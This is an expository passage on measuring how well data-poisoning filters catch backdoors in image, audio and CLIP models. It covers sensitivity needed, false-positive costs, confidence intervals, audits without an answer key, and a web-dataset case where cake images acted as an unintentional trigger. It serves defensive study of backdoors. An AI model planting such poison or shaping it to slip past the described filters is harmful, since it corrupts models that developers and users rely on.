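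Filters for audio data can need even higher sensitivity. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tests a filter for voice-command data in which the trigger is a noise such as a clap or a whistle. A few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. Removing 99.0% of the poison left 54 recordings, so the attacker must have planted about 5,400. To leave fewer than 36, the filter would need a sensitivity above 99.3%. Classification accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout, so a developer monitoring it would not have noticed the attack.

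### Filters that caught most of the poison and still failed

Qi and colleagues report each filter's sensitivity and the attack success rate after retraining, averaged over three runs. In one test, they poisoned 1% (about 392) of the 39,211 training images in GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They used the Blend attack, which overlays a faint pattern on the whole image. In the table below, the number of poisoned images left after filtering is calculated from the 392.

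| Filter | Sensitivity | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 392 | 98.2% |
| STRIP | 58.4% | 163 | 89.9% |
| Frequency | 93.6% | 25 | 75.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.7% | 25 | 72.9% |
| SCAn | 95.5% | 18 | 37.0% |
| Activation clustering | 95.6% | 17 | 71.8% |
| SPECTRE | 98.7% | 5 | 14.6% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 0 | 1.4% |

Activation clustering caught more than 95% of the poison, but the backdoor still worked on 72% of triggered images after the model was trained on the remaining data. Qi and colleagues count a defence as successful if the backdoor works on fewer than 20% of triggered images. By that standard, a filter for this attack needs a sensitivity of almost 99%.

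They have a separate test for sensitivity, which a detector passes if it scores above 80%. Four filters in the table pass that test but fail the one for attack success. The opposite happened with the Adap-Patch attack on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE caught only 77.8% of the poison, but attack success fell from 100% to 1.1%. SPECTRE missed about 33 of the 150 poisoned images. The Frequency filter missed about 52, and attack success was still 98.5%.

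Some attacks need far more poison to succeed. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, SCAn caught 87.7% of 2,500 poisoned images. About 308 remained, many times more than in the failures on traffic signs, but the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time. This may be partly because WaNet also adds 5,000 cover samples, which are correctly labelled images with the trigger. If the filter leaves them in place, they train the network to ignore the trigger.

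*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that attacks failed when only tens of poisoned images remained. In the same experiments, spectral signatures and activation clustering left many attacks as strong as they were without a defence, even though the evaluators gave both methods the target class.

An evaluator therefore needs a curve for the particular attack, dataset and network. Even then, the poisoned images a filter misses may not affect the model as a random sample of them would. SCAn and activation clustering left almost the same number of poisoned traffic signs, but attack success was 37% after SCAn and 72% after activation clustering. Chance may explain part of the gap, because SCAn's figure had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs. To test whether the missed images differ from a random sample, an evaluator could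 delete the same number of poisoned images at random, retrain, and compare attack success with the result after filtering.

(One pair of entries in Qi and colleagues' tables is hard to believe. Activation clustering caught none of the poison from the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 in any run, but attack success after retraining was 1.7%, down from 99.9%. When the same method caught none of the poison from four other attacks with strong backdoors, attack success stayed above 97%. One of the Trojan figures is probably a misprint.)

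### Using the flags without deleting

The sensitivity a defender needs also depends on how they use the flagged samples. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which edits the trained network instead of retraining it. It removed the BadNets backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison, although overall accuracy fell significantly. It failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes without adding a trigger.

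*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes both deleting the flagged images and using them to repair the backdoored network. The repair trains the network to get the flagged images wrong and then fine-tunes it on the rest. This can make false alarms more harmful than they are with deletion, because the network learns not to call a wrongly flagged dog a dog instead of just losing that image from its training data.

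Chan and Ong relabel the flagged images with the source class, add the recovered trigger signal to images from other classes, and train the existing network for one more epoch (one pass through the data). In the airplane-to-bird attack with a single-pixel trigger, their detector caught 84.4% of the poisoned images and missed about 78. After the extra epoch, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time. This result doesn't show that deleting the detected images and retraining would have worked equally well.

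### The cost of filtering clean data

Filtering a dataset that contains no poison gives the defender no benefit and can lower the trained model's accuracy. Qi and colleagues measured this loss on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where a network trained on the unfiltered data had an accuracy of 94.1%.

| Filter | Clean images removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| Confusion Training, 2,000 trusted images | 2.2% | 92.2% |
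| SCAn | 2.4% | 92.8% |
| Activation clustering | 3.5% | 91.6% |
| SentiNet | 5.0% | 93.4% |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 92.0% |
| STRIP | 10.3% | 92.8% |
| Confusion Training, 250 trusted images | 12.5% | 92.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 15.0% | 91.3% |

A higher false positive rate doesn't always lower accuracy. STRIP removed three times as many images as activation clustering, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points with STRIP and 2.5 with activation clustering. Confusion Training removed almost six times as many images when it had 250 trusted images as when it had 2,000, and accuracy was about the same.

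A plausible explanation is that activation clustering removes images from very few classes. In these tests it removed any cluster that held less than 35% of its class, which in CIFAR-10 means up to 1,750 images. On average it removed 3.5% of the dataset, which is also 1,750 images. STRIP and SentiNet (which looks for small regions that dominate the network's prediction) test images one at a time, so the images they remove are probably spread over more classes. Qi and colleagues don't list the removed images by class, so this is a guess.

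The false positive rate on clean data can also differ between evaluators. Hou and colleagues found that Confusion Training flagged 7.9% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% in Qi and colleagues' main test. Hou and colleagues also found that it flagged 18.65% of unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet. A defender should measure how much clean data a detector discards, using data as close as possible to the real dataset.

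### Which clean samples are lost

Armory has two measures of how unevenly a filter removes clean data. One of them, filter bias, compares typical and unusual images within the same class. Armory divides each class into these two groups using the images' activations in a separate, pretrained network. Filter bias is the share of typical images removed minus the share of unusual images removed. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the filter removes equal shares of both groups.

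The other measure, filter perplexity, compares classes. Let pᵢ be the share of false positives that belong to class i, and qᵢ the share of all clean images that belong to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart these two distributions are:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Armory's printed formula, exp(KL), needs a minus sign to fit the documented range of 0 to 1. The corrected version, exp(−KL), equals 1 when the false positives follow the same distribution as the clean data.

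Suppose two filters each remove 500 images from an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so both have a specificity of 99%. The dog class has 4,500 typical images and 500 unusual ones, such as dogs in snow. Filter A removes 50 images from every class and is no more likely to remove unusual images than typical ones. Filter B removes only dog images, most of them unusual.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images removed | 500 | 500 |
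| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Typical dogs removed | 45 of 4,500 (1%) | 100 of 4,500 (2.2%) |
| Unusual dogs removed | 5 of 500 (1%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Filter bias, dog class | 0 | −0.78 |
| Filter perplexity, exp(−KL) | 1 | 0.1 |

Filter B leaves the network only 100 unusual dogs to learn from. If its accuracy on such dogs fell from 80% to 50%, and they made up a tenth of the test dogs, accuracy on the dog class would fall by 3 points and overall accuracy by 0.3 points. A developer could easily mistake that for random variation between training runs.

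Armory can detect this harm by measuring model bias, which is the network's accuracy on typical images minus its accuracy on unusual ones. If filtering left accuracy on typical dogs at 96% but lowered accuracy on unusual dogs from 80% to 50%, model bias would rise from 0.16 to 0.46. The bias before filtering is needed for comparison because unusual images are usually harder even for a network trained on all the data.

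Neither bias nor perplexity is enough alone. If each class had 500 unusual images, a filter that removed 50 of them from each class would have a perfect perplexity of 1 but a bias of −0.10 in every class. Perplexity also ignores the number of images lost. Any filter whose false positives are all dogs scores 0.1 here, whether it removes five dogs or 500. A detector that searches only the suspected target class will always score low.

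Armory also reports the p-value of a chi-squared test for each class and treats a higher value as a sign of less bias. But the p-value depends on class size too. If a filter removes 1% of typical images and 2% of unusual ones, the p-value is about 0.04 for the 5,000 dogs, but about one in ten billion for a class ten times as large with the same proportions. The removal rates are easier to compare across datasets.

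## Scores from few or unknown poisons

A detector that catches 24 of 25 planted poisons and one that catches 473 of 500 both have a sensitivity of about 95%. The first result is much weaker evidence, because each catch moves the score by 4 percentage points. The problem is worse outside a test, where nobody knows which samples are poisoned.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual textbook formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of samples. It works badly when n is small or when p is close to 0 or 100%, as detector scores tend to be.

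Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tried the formula on simulated tests of language models. With 100 yes-or-no results per test, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval, with z = 1.96, is

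(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Poisons caught | Sensitivity | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 of 500 | 94.6% | 92.6% to 96.6% | 92.3% to 96.3% | 92.2% to 96.4% |
| 24 of 25 | 96.0% | 88.3% to 103.7% | 80.5% to 99.3% | 79.6% to 99.9% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. It captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually a little wider than necessary. By either of the better methods, a detector that caught 24 of 25 poisons could have a true sensitivity as low as about 80%.

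If a detector flags none of 50,000 clean images, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.006%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms would be (1 − 0.00006)^50,000, or about 5%. The textbook formula for a confidence interval instead gives 0 to 0, as if the detector could never raise a false alarm.

If a detector makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. A detector that catches all of 300 planted poisons therefore has a sensitivity of at least 99%, with the same confidence. The filter for the larger text corpus needed a false positive rate of 1 in 1.1 million for half its flags to be right. To confirm that rate, an evaluator would have to run it on about 3.3 million clean documents without a false alarm.

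### One training run is one result

These intervals treat each image as a separate trial. That is reasonable for a fixed filter and a random sample of images, but not for a detector that trains a network on the data, because the same network affects the result for every image.

Tamang ran activation clustering five times on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Three runs flagged nothing, and any one of them alone would put the false positive rate below 0.006%. In the other two, the rate was at least 500 times that limit. Tamang suggests that some networks develop a natural subgroup within a clean class, which k-means then splits off. The sample size for estimating how often this happens is five, not 250,000, and two in five gives a Clopper–Pearson interval from 5% to 85%.

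Runs don't always differ this much. On a set of small chest X-rays with 471 poisoned images, Tamang's five runs caught between 466 and 471 of them and never flagged a clean one. Sampling error alone would produce about that much variation. An evaluator can find out whether a detector's results vary more than that only by repeating the training.

The choice of class pair can matter even more. In Chan and Ong's nine overlay tests, activation clustering caught 2,728 of 4,500 poisoned images, or 60.6%, but the standard deviation of sensitivity across class pairs was 35 percentage points. Treating the images as independent gives a confidence interval from 59% to 62%, while using the nine separate results gives one from about 34% to 87%. The 4,500 images therefore estimate the average over class pairs about as precisely as 18 independent images would. Even the wider interval is rough, because it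 is based on only nine results, and Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for grouped data also fail in small samples.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports both kinds of uncertainty. One comparison replaces the poisoned network's features with those of DINOv2, a public image network that wasn't trained on the suspect labels. For trucks relabelled as deer, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.71, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.73. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the images at random and recalculates the score. It doesn't include the variation from retraining the poisoned network.

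The paper also reports attack success after filtering the data and retraining the classifier three times for each of four class pairs. It averaged 0.2% for truck to deer (standard deviation 0.2 points) and 24.3% for dog to cat (standard deviation 2.5 points). Three more runs on truck to deer would have revealed little about dog to cat.

The paper acknowledges that it covers few class pairs. Before running any attack, it counted the images in each source class that an attacker could relabel without most of their nearest neighbours disagreeing with the new label. In 29 of the 90 class pairs there were no such images, and the filter should work best on these pairs. The paper trained classifiers for only one of the 29, so it describes its evidence for that group as a single observation.

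Detection scores can vary between training runs even when the attack's success rate barely changes. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained networks with five seeds to see how much measures of a backdoor's visibility vary. Attack success varied by less than half a point for three of the four attacks. Some visibility measures varied by a few per cent between seeds, but two varied by about 17%.

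The type of network matters too. Huang and colleagues tested SLOF, one of their neighbour-based scores, on ten attacks against CLIP. Its AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.9996 with a ResNet-50 image encoder, but between 0.715 and 0.985 with a ViT-B/16. (The lowest figure was for a clean-label backdoor that worked only 19% of the time, so part of the drop may reflect weak attacks.)

Evaluators should vary the seed, the trigger, the class pair and the network, and report every result along with the spread for each factor. Abad and colleagues advise choosing different kinds of attacks instead of just adding more. They also warn against testing only the hardest attacks, because some defences fail on simple ones.

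A detector might catch most of the poison in all ten attacks in a test. If those ten were a random sample of possible attacks, the detector could still fail on up to 26% of the rest. Attackers don't choose at random, though, so the worst result deserves as much attention as the average.

### Auditing a dataset without an answer key

In a real audit, the defender can still learn something by reviewing samples and planting known poison. For example, a detector might flag 25,000 of a million samples.

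Reviewing flagged samples gives an estimate of precision. If reviewers check 400 drawn at random from all the flagged samples and confirm 80 as poisoned, the estimated precision is 20%, with a Wilson interval from 16% to 24%. The flagged samples therefore include roughly 4,100 to 6,000 poisoned ones. The draw needs to be random because the highest-scoring samples are probably more likely to be poisoned than the rest.

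Precision doesn't measure how much poison the detector missed. To estimate that, reviewers have to check a random subset of the 975,000 unflagged samples. If 5,000 of the flagged samples are poisoned, sensitivity is at least 80% as long as the detector missed no more than 1,250 others. Reviewers can be 95% confident of this if they check about 2,300 unflagged samples and find no poison.

The number of reviews needed rises quickly as poison gets rarer. If the flags include only 500 poisoned samples, the same conclusion requires about 23,000 reviews. If they include 50, it requires about 200,000, which would take more than 3,300 hours at one review a minute.

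These figures also assume that reviewers recognise poisoned samples. In the experiment that Han and colleagues cite, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned samples when the labels were correct. If reviewers recognise only one poisoned sample in seven, the true limit on the number missed is seven times as high, and their estimate of precision will be too low.

Evaluators can plant known poison in a copy of the dataset, so they don't have to recognise which samples are poisoned. If the detector catches 473 of 500 planted samples, its sensitivity to that kind of poison is about 92% to 96% in that run. Its sensitivity to a real attack may be different, because the attacker may have used another trigger or a cleverer disguise. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI, calls data auditing "significantly underdeveloped" and lists the detection of disguised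 poison among its most important open problems.

Planting poisoned samples to test a detector can also change how well it performs, because many detectors respond to the amount of poison in the data. A defender can limit this effect by planting different amounts in separate copies of the dataset. The defender should then train the real model on the original dataset.

### Estimating the base rate from the flags

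If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are known, the share of samples it flags gives an estimate of the base rate. Let r be the share flagged, π the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of poisoned samples that the detector caught and clean samples that it flagged by mistake:

r = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives

r = (1 − Sp) + π × (Se + Sp − 1)

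and solving for π gives

π = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for disease screening. Its numerator is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, and its denominator is Youden's index.

Suppose the detector flags 2.5% of samples and has a sensitivity of 95%. If its specificity is 98%, the estimated share of poisoned samples is 0.005 / 0.93, or about 0.54%, which is about 5,400 in a million. If its specificity is 97.5%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms account for all the flags. At 97%, the estimate is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flag rate is below the false positive rate.

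Estimating a small base rate therefore requires a very precise measurement of specificity. The table shows the effect of sampling error in specificity alone, when the evaluator has measured it as 98%.

| Clean samples in the specificity test | 95% interval for specificity | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.9% to 98.7% | 0 to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% to 98.3% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 97.9% to 98.1% | 0.4% to 0.6% |

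Errors in the sensitivity and the flag rate add to this uncertainty. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) divides the variance of the estimate into these three parts and notes that measuring sensitivity or specificity on more samples can sometimes reduce it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) simulates all three by drawing new values for each 10,000 times, recalculating the estimate each time, and replacing impossible negative estimates with zero.

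The correction is much more reliable when what is being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it in a security audit of add-ons for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable, and on a hand-checked set of 200 it had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The correction raised the figure only to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and the false alarms almost cancelled out.

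The formula also assumes that both scores are the same on the audited data as they were in the test. Tamang's activation clustering caught 96% of the poison when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but flagged nothing when 10% was. Applying the formula to the 10% dataset with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 100% would give a base rate of zero, even though 5,000 images were poisoned. With the true sensitivity of 0%, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and gives no estimate.

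*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports the same problem with an automated checker of AI agents. When the checker flagged nothing, no correction could recover the true failure rate. The paper also warns against combining scores for different units. For poisoned text, this means a sensitivity measured per document shouldn't be used in a formula with a flag rate measured per token.

### Birthday cakes in a web dataset

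Huang and colleagues tried their detector on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, without planting any poison. Many of the links had expired, so they could obtain only 2.3 million images with their captions. They trained a CLIP model on these, ranked the images by DAO score, and inspected the highest-ranked ones by hand.

They found two kinds of anomaly. Some images were placeholders with the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing pictures. Others were similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number icon. The cake images appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. At that rate, a detection batch of 2,048 images contains fewer than one cake image on average, which suits a method that looks for isolated images.

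Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes worked as an unintentional backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image to the cake caption. The pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images with their own model. A second pattern worked on 98.92% with a public model trained on CC12M, a larger web dataset. As a control, they ran the search twice with a caption about great white sharks, and those patterns worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of images.

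This is good evidence that the models respond strongly to the cakes, but the control wasn't quite fair because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values. A clear picture of a shark might also pull an image towards a caption about sharks, just as adding a tennis ball can make a network output "tennis ball". Starting the control from a photograph of a shark would have been a better test.

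The audit confirmed no deliberate poison. Huang and colleagues don't report how many images they checked, and they didn't review a sample of low-ranked ones, so readers can't calculate precision or put a limit on the number of poisoned images the detector missed. The audit does show that a detector can find data worth removing from a real dataset. In separate tests on poisoned versions of CC3M, deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images changed CLIP's clean accuracy by at most about one point. Huang and colleagues attribute this small change to junk such as the placeholders.

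### Who decides what counts as poison

Suppose an audit like this flagged 1,000 images, made up of the 798 cakes, 150 placeholders and 52 ordinary photographs. Its precision would depend entirely on what the reviewers counted as a hit.

| An image counts as a hit if | Hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker planted it | 0 | 0% |
| It works as a trigger | 798 | 79.8% |
| The developer would want to remove it | 948 | 94.8% |

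Only the first rule gives scores that can be compared with those from planted poison. But reviewers often can't apply it by looking at the images, because natural outliers can be hard to distinguish from poison. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* page lists this difficulty among the method's limitations.

Evidence about an image's origin can help show whether it was poisoned. Reviewers could check whether all 798 cake pictures came from one website, whether the site had recently changed owners, and whether the pictures had been on it for years. The caption reads like one from a series of stock pictures, which would be an innocent explanation.

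People who didn't build the detector should apply whichever rule the evaluator chose in advance. Otherwise the developers could count every odd image as a success. Whoever is responsible for the model should decide separately whether to delete the cake images, and can reasonably base that decision on the images' effect instead of their origin.

Reviewers also need an "undecided" category, with precision calculated once counting those samples as clean and once counting them as poisoned. If 40 of the 400 flagged samples in the earlier audit were undecided, in addition to the 80 confirmed as poisoned, precision would be between 20% and 30%, before allowing for sampling error.
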